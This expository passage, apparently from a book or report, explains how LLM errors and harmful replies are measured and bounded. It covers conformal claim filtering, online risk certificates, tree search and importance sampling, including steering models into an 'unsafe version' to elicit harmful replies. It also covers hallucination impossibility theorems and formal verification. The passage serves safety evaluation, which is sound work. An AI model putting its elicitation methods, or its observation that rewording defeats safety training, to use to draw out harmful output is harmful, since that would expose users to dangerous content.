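Counting failures measures a model's failure rate but doesn't reduce it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a way to reduce the rate to a chosen level by deleting claims. A program splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, deletes those that score too low, and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

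Suppose a model has written four claims about a bridge:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932. | 0.9 | Yes |
| It carries a railway. | 0.8 | Yes |
| It cost two million pounds. | 0.6 | No |
| A local firm supplied the steel. | 0.4 | Yes |

If the program keeps only claims that score above 0.6, every claim left is true, but it also deletes the true claim about the steel. The lowest safe threshold for this answer is 0.6, the score of its highest-scoring false claim.

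The developer then sets a threshold for future answers with conformal prediction, which Sinha used to calibrate a detector. Here the developer labels the claims in n answers and finds the lowest safe threshold for each answer. For an error rate of α, the developer uses the kth smallest of these thresholds, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 labelled answers and an error rate of 10 per cent, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90.

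The proof compares a new answer with the original 99. If all 100 answers are exchangeable and no thresholds tie, the new answer's safe threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. For ranks 1 to 90, it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the original thresholds, so the filter deletes every false claim. For the other ten ranks, at least one false claim gets through. The filtered answer therefore has a 90 per cent probability of containing no false claims.

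This argument doesn't require good confidence scores. Even random scores would give 90 per cent, but the filter would have to delete far more true claims. A detector like those described in the previous section can supply the scores, and its quality determines how much of the text the filter keeps.

Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by sampling five more answers from GPT-4 and scoring each claim by how many of them contained it. A false claim that the model repeats every time gets the top score. If more than 10 per cent of the labelled answers contain such a claim, a 90 per cent guarantee raises the threshold to the top score, and the filter deletes almost everything.

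Strict targets also need many labels. With 99 labelled answers, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1 per cent, unless it deletes every claim. To guarantee an error rate of one in a million, the developer would need 999,999 labelled answers.

### What the 90 per cent covers

The 90 per cent is an average over new answers and over possible sets of labelled examples. A developer who labels one set of 99 answers gets a threshold whose true success rate may be above or below 90 per cent. If there are no ties, this rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points and falls below 87 per cent about one time in six. Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 answers for each type of task. When they repeatedly calibrated on one half and tested on the other, the average success rate closely matched the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

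The average can also hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 80 per cent of questions concern famous people and the rest concern obscure people, and the filtered answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time for the first group and 42 per cent for the second. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 42 = 10 per cent, as promised, but a user who asks only about obscure people gets a wrong answer almost half the time.

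Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, identify this weakness and adapt the method so that the guarantee also accounts for features such as the topic. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) covers overlapping groups, such as scientists and women. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also gives a separate guarantee for each group. The guarantee in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) still holds on average over all cases.

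A developer who calibrates each group separately needs labelled answers for every group. An error rate of 10 per cent requires at least nine per group, and with only nine, the filter has to use the highest of those nine answers' safe thresholds. A guarantee for one particular answer would require a group of one, with no other cases from which to calculate it.

A change in the questions can invalidate the guarantee, because the new answer's rank is no longer equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that answer from reference documents and found that the guarantee failed when the questions differed from the labelled examples or when the researchers introduced misleading material. The labelled examples must therefore closely match the conditions of use, and someone has to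 keep checking that they still do.

Mohri and Hashimoto acted as the oracle themselves, labelling the claims with the help of Google searches. They counted subjective statements as correct, so their guarantee allows an answer full of opinions.

### Correct because nothing is left

An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so it counts as correct under the method. In principle, a system could meet a 90 per cent guarantee by returning an empty answer nine times out of ten and a false answer the tenth time.

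The original results were much better than that. When GPT-4 wrote short biographies, only about a quarter were free of false claims. The filter raised that share to about 80 per cent and kept around half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, it improved correctness by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. A model that makes fewer errors than GPT-4 would lose less text at the same target.

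But the text left after filtering may not be what the user wanted. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed a blues musician, a politician, an American football player and a screenwriter. Filtering removed all but the musician. The remaining answer was true but useless to someone looking for the screenwriter.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting how often an answer still contains any claims after filtering, and how often those non-empty answers are correct. Suppose that out of 100 filtered answers, 60 are empty, 30 are correct and 10 contain an error. The usual measure counts empty answers as correct and gives 90 per cent, but only 75 per cent of the non-empty answers are correct. They also measure whether an answer still contains enough information to resolve the question. They found that filtered answers were often of little use when the target for correctness was high.

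Deleting claims is especially a problem for reasoning, because the original method judges each step separately and may delete a step but keep a conclusion that relied on it. For this reason, *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning.

### A running guarantee for one deployment

Suppose a hospital updates its model every week and checks its error figures every day. A threshold calibrated once may become invalid as the model changes. The more often the hospital checks, the more likely it also is to see a misleadingly good result by chance. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes a method for this situation. A contract sets an error budget α, the largest acceptable share of released answers that fail a check. The system releases an answer only if its confidence passes a cutoff.

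For each of 15 possible cutoffs, a program keeps a running score that starts at 1. Whenever an answer would pass the cutoff, the program multiplies the score by one of two factors:

- 1 + λα if the answer passes the check
- 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails

The program sets λ, the size of the bet, from earlier results. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the score is multiplied by 1.025 when an answer passes and by 0.525 when it fails. If exactly 5 per cent of answers fail, the expected factor is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If more than 5 per cent fail, the score tends to shrink.

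By a theorem called Ville's inequality, an unsafe cutoff then has at most a one in 600 chance of ever reaching a score of 600, however long the program runs and however often anyone looks. A score of 600 is therefore strong evidence that a cutoff is safe, and the system uses the loosest cutoff that has reached that score. Over all 15 cutoffs, the chance of certifying an unsafe one is at most 15 ÷ 600, or 2.5 per cent. In this example, a cutoff needs about 260 successes in a row to qualify, and each failure cancels about 26 successes.

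The proof doesn't need exchangeability, but it does require updates to take place between answers, so that the model and its confidence scores are fixed before each result comes in. Loosening the cutoff must never lower the failure rate. A safe cutoff must stay safe, or get worse by no more than an amount the operator declares in advance.

The theorem limits the share of failures to α plus a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of released answers. The paper does not give the constants in this margin. If the main constant were 1 and the accepted risk parameter were 5 per cent, the margin's main term would be about 22 percentage points after 100 answers and 2 points after 10,000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an early cluster of failures, although Khosravi and Huo cite that danger as a reason for developing the method.

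The measured results were better than the theorem guarantees. In 480 replayed streams of questions, the share of failures never exceeded the budget. Across the eight benchmarks in the main comparison, the system released an average of 53 per cent of its answers. But six of the eight used a failure budget of 20 or 25 per cent, far looser than the 5 per cent in the paper's hospital example. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the system released 39 per cent of its answers, and 11 per cent of those were wrong.

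Another 100 streams came from models that the researchers updated between batches of questions. None exceeded its budget, and the system released at least half of the answers in each setting. The researchers also arranged questions in difficult orders. The system again stayed within budget, but in 9 of the 16 settings it did so by releasing no answers. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes the method as "non-refusing" in every setting.

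The guarantee covers only the failures that the check can find. The check also has to run on every answer, including those the system withholds, or the program cannot certify a looser cutoff. If the check is quick, like a rule about maximum doses, the hospital could run it before showing any answer and block those that fail. The method is more useful when the result comes later, such as after a pharmacist reviews the day's answers.

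### Adding up the harmful branches

Sampling uses only the model's replies, but anyone who runs an open model can also read the probability of each token. Nazeri and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate a lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply to one prompt. They represent all possible replies as a tree that starts at the end of the prompt, where each branch adds one token.

Suppose a reply begins with "Well" 4 per cent of the time, "sure" follows 10 per cent of the time, and a forbidden word comes next 5 per cent of the time. This branch has a probability of 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0002. No reply belongs to two branches, so the program can add up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Branches it has not explored can only increase the total, so the sum is a lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply. This limit needs no confidence level, because the program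 calculates the probabilities exactly instead of estimating them.

The program cannot explore the whole tree, so it looks for branches likely to lead to harmful replies. The researchers first compare the model's internal states on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to find a direction associated with harm. The program then expands partial replies that have a high probability and internal states close to that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful replies, and the resulting lower limit is smaller but still correct.

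The researchers ran seven experiments on three small open models, using requests for dangerous or illegal help. Each experiment covered ten combinations of temperature and number of candidate tokens. In most settings, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower limit was zero. The tree search found some in all but two settings, with lower limits ranging from about 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

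The comparison was demanding for sampling because each method could generate only about 1,000 tokens per setting. The reported limits imply that this allowed 11 to 95 sampled replies. When none were harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate was between 4 and 28 per cent. In six settings, sampling found harmful replies, and its lower limit was much higher than the tree search's. In one of these, 10 per cent of the samples were harmful, and sampling gave a lower limit of 2.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, while the tree search gave about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

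A high lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply can show that a model is dangerous, but a low one cannot show that it is safe, because the true probability may be much higher. A lower limit of 10⁻¹⁴, for example, is compatible with a true rate of 10 per cent. If the true rate were 10⁻¹⁴, people could send the prompt a billion times a day and see a harmful reply about once in 270 years.

To get an upper limit from the tree, the program would have to add up the probabilities of the harmless replies and subtract the total from 1. But a 100-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 0.00003, so the program would need tens of thousands of such replies to cover most of the distribution. An upper limit for every prompt would be harder still, for reasons a later section explains.

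In six of the seven experiments, the oracle was a list of forbidden words. One list included ordinary words such as "fire". Some replies counted as harmful even though they contained a partial refusal or a warning before the listed word. A limit based on such a list may therefore exceed the real chance that a reply helps somebody do harm.

The program also stops exploring a branch as soon as the oracle classifies it as harmful, and counts all possible continuations as harmful. This is reasonable for a forbidden word, which stays in the text whatever follows. It doesn't work for false statements, because a model may correct itself, as in "The bridge opened in 1923. Sorry, that should be 1932." Suppose the first sentence has a probability of 2 per cent and the model corrects it half the time. Only 1 per cent of replies leave the wrong year uncorrected, but the program would report a lower limit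 of 2 per cent. Checking only finished replies would avoid this error but make the search much slower.

### Estimating what ordinary sampling misses

Developers who can accept an estimate instead of a strict limit have more efficient options. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often rare harmful replies occur in five small open models. The 313 harmful requests used no tricks to get around the models' safety training, and a trained classifier judged the replies. For each request, the table compares one reply, written by always choosing the most probable token, with 10,000 random samples.

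| Model | Requests with a harmful reply on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one reply per request would have missed most of these cases. But the lowest figures in the last column are uncertain. If the classifier wrongly flagged one safe reply in 50,000, it would flag at least one reply for 18 per cent of requests, about the figure for Olmo-3-7B.

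To avoid taking 10,000 samples, the researchers altered each model's internal states to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. They sampled from the unsafe version and corrected for the difference, a technique called importance sampling:

estimated risk = average over samples of [P(reply) ÷ Q(reply)] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Here P is the original model's probability and Q is the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version writes each harmful reply 5,000 times as often as the original. If 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, each counts as 1/5,000, and the estimated risk is (250 × 1/5,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the developer would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful replies.

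In the experiments, this method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get the same results. It also worked for hallucinations, in a test that used 20 leading questions and had another language model judge the answers. The gain was smaller than for rarer behaviour because ordinary sampling already finds frequent errors.

The estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low. Suppose half of a model's harmful replies belong to a type that the unsafe version hardly ever writes. Nearly every run will contain no replies of that type, and its estimate will be about half of the true risk. The method therefore doesn't provide an upper limit on the risk.

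Small changes in wording can also change the risk enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. Phi-4's estimated risk on one request, which asked for advice on demeaning people, rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A certificate for one prompt therefore gives little protection when the same request is worded differently.

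Developers would like to use such estimates to predict the worst case among many future prompts. Anthropic notes that an evaluation might cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day. If F is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher risk is

1 − Fⁿ

If one prompt in a thousand has a risk above 10 per cent, a batch of 1,000 prompts has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both parts. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can predict the risk from new kinds of request.

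Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only prompts and replies, so it could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method finds the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, generates similar prompts, and repeats this with a higher threshold for extremeness each time. If each of three stages keeps the most extreme tenth, replies as extreme as those in the final group have an estimated probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The method needed as few as 200 replies.

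The program builds its prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. They studied excessively long and repetitive replies, which suit the method because a reply can become a little longer or more repetitive at each stage. Applying the method to false dates would be harder, because a developer cannot tell from the reply "1932" how close the model was to writing "1923" without also seeing the probabilities.

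## Do theorems show that hallucination cannot be eliminated?

Sampling and calibration can limit how often a model errs, but they don't show whether its errors can be eliminated. Since 2023, theorists have published several proofs that hallucination is unavoidable in some sense, and journalists have reported that nobody can stop it. The theorems define hallucination differently, and some cover much less than the papers' titles suggest.

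### A truth designed to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function h, meaning that a program can work out its output h(s) for any input s in finite time. It treats the truth as another computable function f that gives the one correct output for each input. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, h(s) differs from f(s) for at least one s.

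Their proof uses the diagonal argument, with which Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Suppose we list all the models of some class and all possible questions, and then define f from the models' own answers:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
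| Truth f | no | yes | no |

The true answer f differs from Model 0's answer on Question 0, from Model 1's answer on Question 1, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the infinite list has a matching question, so every model is wrong at least once. With free-text answers, f can also differ from the answers of all the models from 0 to i on Question i, which makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

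Training a model on f doesn't prevent the contradiction. Xu and colleagues count each stage of training as a separate model and order the list so that Model k has been trained on the answers to at most the first k questions, 0 to k − 1. The correct answer to Question k can therefore still be chosen to differ from Model k's answer.

The list can contain every model that runs in polynomial time, which includes all current language models. The argument also works for a list of one model, so every computable model gets some truth function f wrong. The proof doesn't connect f with real subjects such as geography or medicine, so it doesn't show that the model is wrong about them. For example, a program that looks up national capitals in a correct table makes no errors about capitals.

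Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, and conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in practice. This conclusion follows only for a model that has to solve every computable problem. Their practical advice is closer to what they prove, since it is about models "used as general problem solvers".

Their definition is also very broad. If f(s) is "1932", then "In 1932" counts as a hallucination, and so does "I don't know" if the definition is read strictly. One task they identify as prone to hallucination is listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings, so a model that runs out of time counts as hallucinating even if everything it wrote was correct.

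Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem for single models does not apply if the model gets information about f from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. A calculator would not be enough, because a model with a calculator is still a computable function, so it hallucinates on some other f. The argument does not work for a model with a database of f's own values, because changing f would also change the model's answers.

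### Infinitely many errors that users hardly ever meet

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely. Suppose users ask Question 1 half the time, Question 2 a quarter of the time, Question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails only on Question 21 and every question after it would fail about once in every million questions asked.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative result by proving that a single truth, which no program can compute, makes every computable model answer incorrectly on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that for any truth and any fixed distribution of questions, enough correct training examples from that distribution can make the probability of an error as small as the developer likes.

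The model in their proof memorises every question and answer in its training data. It returns the stored answer when a question comes up again and otherwise returns a blank, which may count as an error. There are only finitely many questions below any given length, and very long questions are rare, so with enough examples the stored questions account for nearly all the probability.

The amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For an alphabet of 27 characters and questions that nearly always have at most 20 characters, the formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no training method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about the structure of language. No fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

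The theorem still shows that the diagonal argument doesn't explain the errors people see in practice. Suzuki and colleagues attribute those errors to the data or the algorithm. They compare the remaining failures to the rare errors that engineers accept when compressing data, but acknowledge that what is negligible depends on the application. The comparison is weakest when someone is looking for failures. An attacker who sends only questions the model fails on changes the distribution, so the small probability no longer applies.

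### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a result about the share of outputs that are false, which is much closer to what users care about than the number of inputs on which a model fails. The result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Ana's, four about Ben's, one about Carla's and one about Dev's. Good-Turing estimation, a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how likely the next statement is to be about somebody new. The estimate is the share of statements that appear exactly once, here 2 out of 10, or 20 per cent. The reason is that if we set aside each statement in turn, only Carla's and Dev's are missing from the other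 nine, so a statement is new relative to the rest 20 per cent of the time.

A model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if, among all claims to which it gives probability z, the average frequency in the kind of text it was trained on is also z. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen claims at least roughly the total probability that new facts have in the text, about 20 per cent in this example. The training data don't distinguish true unseen claims from false ones, so if the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false claims.

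In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent over the training data:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The proof covers a setting without prompts and assumes that every document is true, contains at most one such fact, and was drawn independently. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, although a more general version relaxes this.

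In general, nobody can prove a minimum hallucination rate much higher than the Good-Turing estimate. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that gives unseen claims exactly that share of its probability, spread evenly among them, so it hallucinates no more often than the estimate.

The bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, or about facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120,523. It also does not cover uncalibrated models. Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because later stages of training can reduce hallucination at the expense of calibration.

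### From judging an answer to writing one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts and abstentions by comparing two tasks: writing a valid output, and judging whether a given output is valid. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible errors. The judging test draws half of its items from true training text and half uniformly from E. Any language model can serve as the judge, by accepting an output if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

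error rate ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted outputs and the total probability that they have in the training distribution.

The proof takes only a few steps. Twice the judging error is the share of true text that the judge rejects plus the share of E that it accepts. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of E accepted is at most the model's chance of writing an accepted error. The share of true text rejected is within δ of the model's chance of writing any rejected output. Part of that chance belongs to rejected errors. The rest belongs to rejected valid outputs, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. Adding everything up gives

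2 × judging error ≤ error rate + |V|/|E| + δ

For example, suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct one, which gives a judging error of one half. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

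The comparison also covers errors caused by a weak model rather than by missing facts. A trigram model, common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

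### If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The central step of the proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, concerns a person who is absent from the training data. Nothing in training depends on that person's birthday, so we can imagine drawing it at random after training has finished. Any judge then has an average error of one half on that person.

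With s = 20 per cent and 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is 0.5 percentage points. The third depends heavily on the amount of data:

| Training examples N | Third term | Minimum error rate if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

If the training set is large enough, a calibrated base model (one with only the initial training on text) must therefore get nearly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Below about 300,000 examples, the bound is negative and rules out nothing. A matching result shows that, with 100 million examples, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1 per cent, so the minimum can't be much higher. The simple 2023 formula would give no information here, because its third term would be 300/364, or 82 per cent.

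The 20 per cent has to be a share of statements, not of people. In the example with Ana and Ben, half of the people appear once, but only 20 per cent of the statements are about someone who appears once. If 20 out of 100 people appear once and the other 80 appear ten times each, that share is 20/820, and the minimum error rate is at most 2.4 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* refers in its summary to 20 per cent of "birthday facts", which is easy to misread as a share of people. The error rate also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training data mention them.

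The term δ matters most for a finished product. Suppose every training example gives a date, and a model answers correctly for everyone in its training data and replies "I don't know" for everyone else. It makes no errors but is badly calibrated, because it never gives a new date, whereas the training text would give one 20 per cent of the time. Its δ is therefore about 20 points, which is large enough that the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

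Kalai and colleagues explain why δ tends to be small after the initial training. This training minimises a loss, which falls as the model gives true text a higher probability. If the total probability of the accepted outputs were too high or too low, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the loss. Later training has other objectives. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

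*Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". It gives the example of a program that avoids hallucinating by using a database of answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's post of the same name distinguishes avoiding hallucination from perfect accuracy, which it expects models never to reach because some real questions have no available answer. The paper argues that hallucination persists after later training largely because most tests reward guessing.

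### Can a detector work if it has seen only true statements?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a program can determine if a model ever produces a falsehood. The paper assumes a countable list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. The detector is given the list but not told which world is real. It receives the true statements of the real world one at a time, and can check whether any given statement is among the model's possible outputs. It succeeds if its verdict on the model is correct from some finite time onward.

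They prove that such a detector exists exactly when a program could identify the real world from the same true statements. A program that has identified the world can detect hallucinations by comparing the model's outputs with it. Conversely, a program that has a detector can use it to identify the world. It goes through a list of possible worlds, treats each one as if it were a model, and runs the detector on it. The data eventually rule out worlds that lack a true statement, and the detector rules out worlds that contain a false one, so the first world left on the list is the real one.

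Identification is impossible for many lists. Suppose the list contains World 0, where every numbered statement is true, World 1, where all but statement 1 are true, World 2, where all but statement 2 are true, and so on. A model asserts every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except World 0. An adversary shows the detector true statements but holds back statement 1. This is what World 1 would look like, so the detector must eventually raise an alarm. The adversary then reveals that statement 1 is true and holds back a later one, which forces another alarm. If this continues forever, every statement turns out to be true and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

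The paper's example is mistaken, although the theorem does not depend on it. The paper claims that detection is impossible when the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. But the smallest number in each world identifies that world and must eventually appear.

Detection becomes possible when the detector also sees examples labelled as wrong. Suppose every statement eventually appears with a correct label, true or false. The detector raises an alarm when it finds a statement labelled false among the model's outputs. If the model can produce a falsehood, the detector will eventually find one, and otherwise it never raises an alarm. This works for every countable list of worlds. Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training with human feedback.

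That support is fairly weak, because the detector in the proof learns nothing general about falsehood. It relies on a complete and error-free answer key, which could take any finite length of time to obtain, and before an alarm nobody can know whether the detector has run long enough. The theorem also concerns a single verdict on everything a model might write. Practical detectors, such as probes and semantic entropy, score individual answers and make some mistakes, so neither half of the result shows how well they can work. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

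### Memory, novelty and coverage

Kalai and Vempala suggested that limited memory might cause some errors about facts that appear often, which their bound does not explain. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) analyses this cause for random facts, assuming perfect data and optimal training. In this setting, when memory is too small to store every fact exactly, the most efficient strategy is to give some falsehoods high confidence rather than forget facts or abstain.

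The memory a model needs per fact depends on the KL divergence between the scores it gives to facts and to non-facts. In the simplest case, the model accepts every fact and a share ε of non-facts, and the divergence is log₂(1/ε) bits. With 10 bits per fact, ε is at least about 1 in 1,000. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for each fact, the model accepts roughly 1,000 of them. Storing the facts in an external database would avoid this particular limit.

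Instead of calibration, *Innovation* (2026) assumes that a model innovates, meaning that it produces statements that were not in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumptions, such a model hallucinates with high probability. The result applies to arbitrary facts, so a model that has learned arithmetic can still write a new and correct sum.

A model can also avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of outputs. Karbasi and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, which shows that for any countable list of worlds, a program that sees only true statements can eventually produce new true statements without further errors. This is possible even for lists where no detector can work, because the program doesn't have to produce every true statement. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the requirement that errors eventually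 stop, allowing them in at most a fraction β of the program's steps in the long run.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) also uses the limits of computation to study how many inputs a system can be guaranteed to answer if it may abstain but must never err. Consider programs that eventually print either 0 or 1 when run on their own code. No program that always finishes can correctly predict which digit each of them prints. A predictor that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on infinitely many of these questions, even though they all have answers. Adding any finite number of the missing answers by hand would still leave infinitely many.

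### What a developer can promise

A system that may abstain can avoid hallucinations entirely, but a promise of zero hallucinations is meaningless unless the developer also states how many questions the system answers, because a system that always abstains would satisfy it. On a fixed set of questions with checked answers, a system can have both a very low hallucination rate and a very high answer rate. The diagonal argument shows that no system can answer every computable question correctly. No theorem described here sets a minimum error rate for a system that answers medical or legal questions from reliable documents and abstains when they don't contain the answer.

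None of the theorems rules out a small error rate either, but the bound for arbitrary facts can be used to check a developer's promise of one. Suppose a developer promises an error rate of 1 per cent on birthdays, with 100 million training examples of which 20 per cent appear once. The minimum is 18.0 per cent minus δ, so δ must be at least 17 points for the promise to hold. A customer can ask what the model does with birthdays it hasn't learned. The promise may be sound if the model abstains or looks them up, but is almost certainly false if it answers from memory as often as the training text would. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes the related point that simple statistics of the training data can be used to estimate hallucination rates, provided the model is well calibrated. Most customers would need the developer's help to make that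 estimate, because they can't count how often each fact appears in the training data.

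## Why is it hard to prove that a language model is safe?

The theorems on inevitable hallucination leave open whether a developer could prove that a particular system is safe. Unlike sampling, such a proof would cover inputs that nobody has tested. The proof needs a specification, a model of the system and its surroundings, and an argument that a computer or a person can check step by step.

For a cash machine that must not pay out more than 300 euros at a time, the specification is the inequality payout ≤ 300. The model describes the machine's program, the chip that runs it and the mechanism that counts the notes. The argument shows that no path through the program orders more than 300 euros. The machine may still pay out 310 euros if two ten-euro notes stick together, because the argument relies on a model in which the mechanism always counts correctly.

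For a language model, even the specification is hard to write. "Every answer is true" has no formal meaning until somebody defines truth for every possible sentence, and a complete definition would amount to a correct table of all facts. "No answer is harmful" is even harder to define, because a warning about which cleaning products produce a toxic gas protects most readers but could help one of them hurt somebody. The network itself is easier to model, because its developers know its weights and arithmetic exactly. But the harm happens outside the network, so the proof must also model the people who read the answers.

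### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, such as robustness. An image classifier is robust around a given photograph if it gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from it. To prove this, a program replaces each pixel value with an interval of permitted values and calculates the interval of possible results at each layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted change can alter the label.

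The intervals tend to become too wide. Suppose a network copies an input between 0 and 1 and later subtracts the copy from the original. The true result is always 0. A program that records only intervals subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1], because it doesn't record that the two numbers are equal. Splitting the input range into ten pieces narrows the result to [−0.1, 0.1]. But with 100 inputs, splitting each range into ten gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to check.

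Better methods track how the numbers depend on one another, but they take more computation. According to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), guarantees for learned systems often rely on "simplified assumptions or computationally expensive procedures". In a language model with hundreds of billions of weights, simple intervals would widen through so many layers that the final limits would exclude almost nothing. A proof would also have to allow for rounding errors like those that produced 80 different texts from one prompt.

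Robustness is often the wrong property for text. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but changing 1932 to 1923 can make a true sentence false. A proof that a detector gives the same result for all sentences within a small distance of each other would also prove that it misses such errors.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems around the three things a proof needs. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

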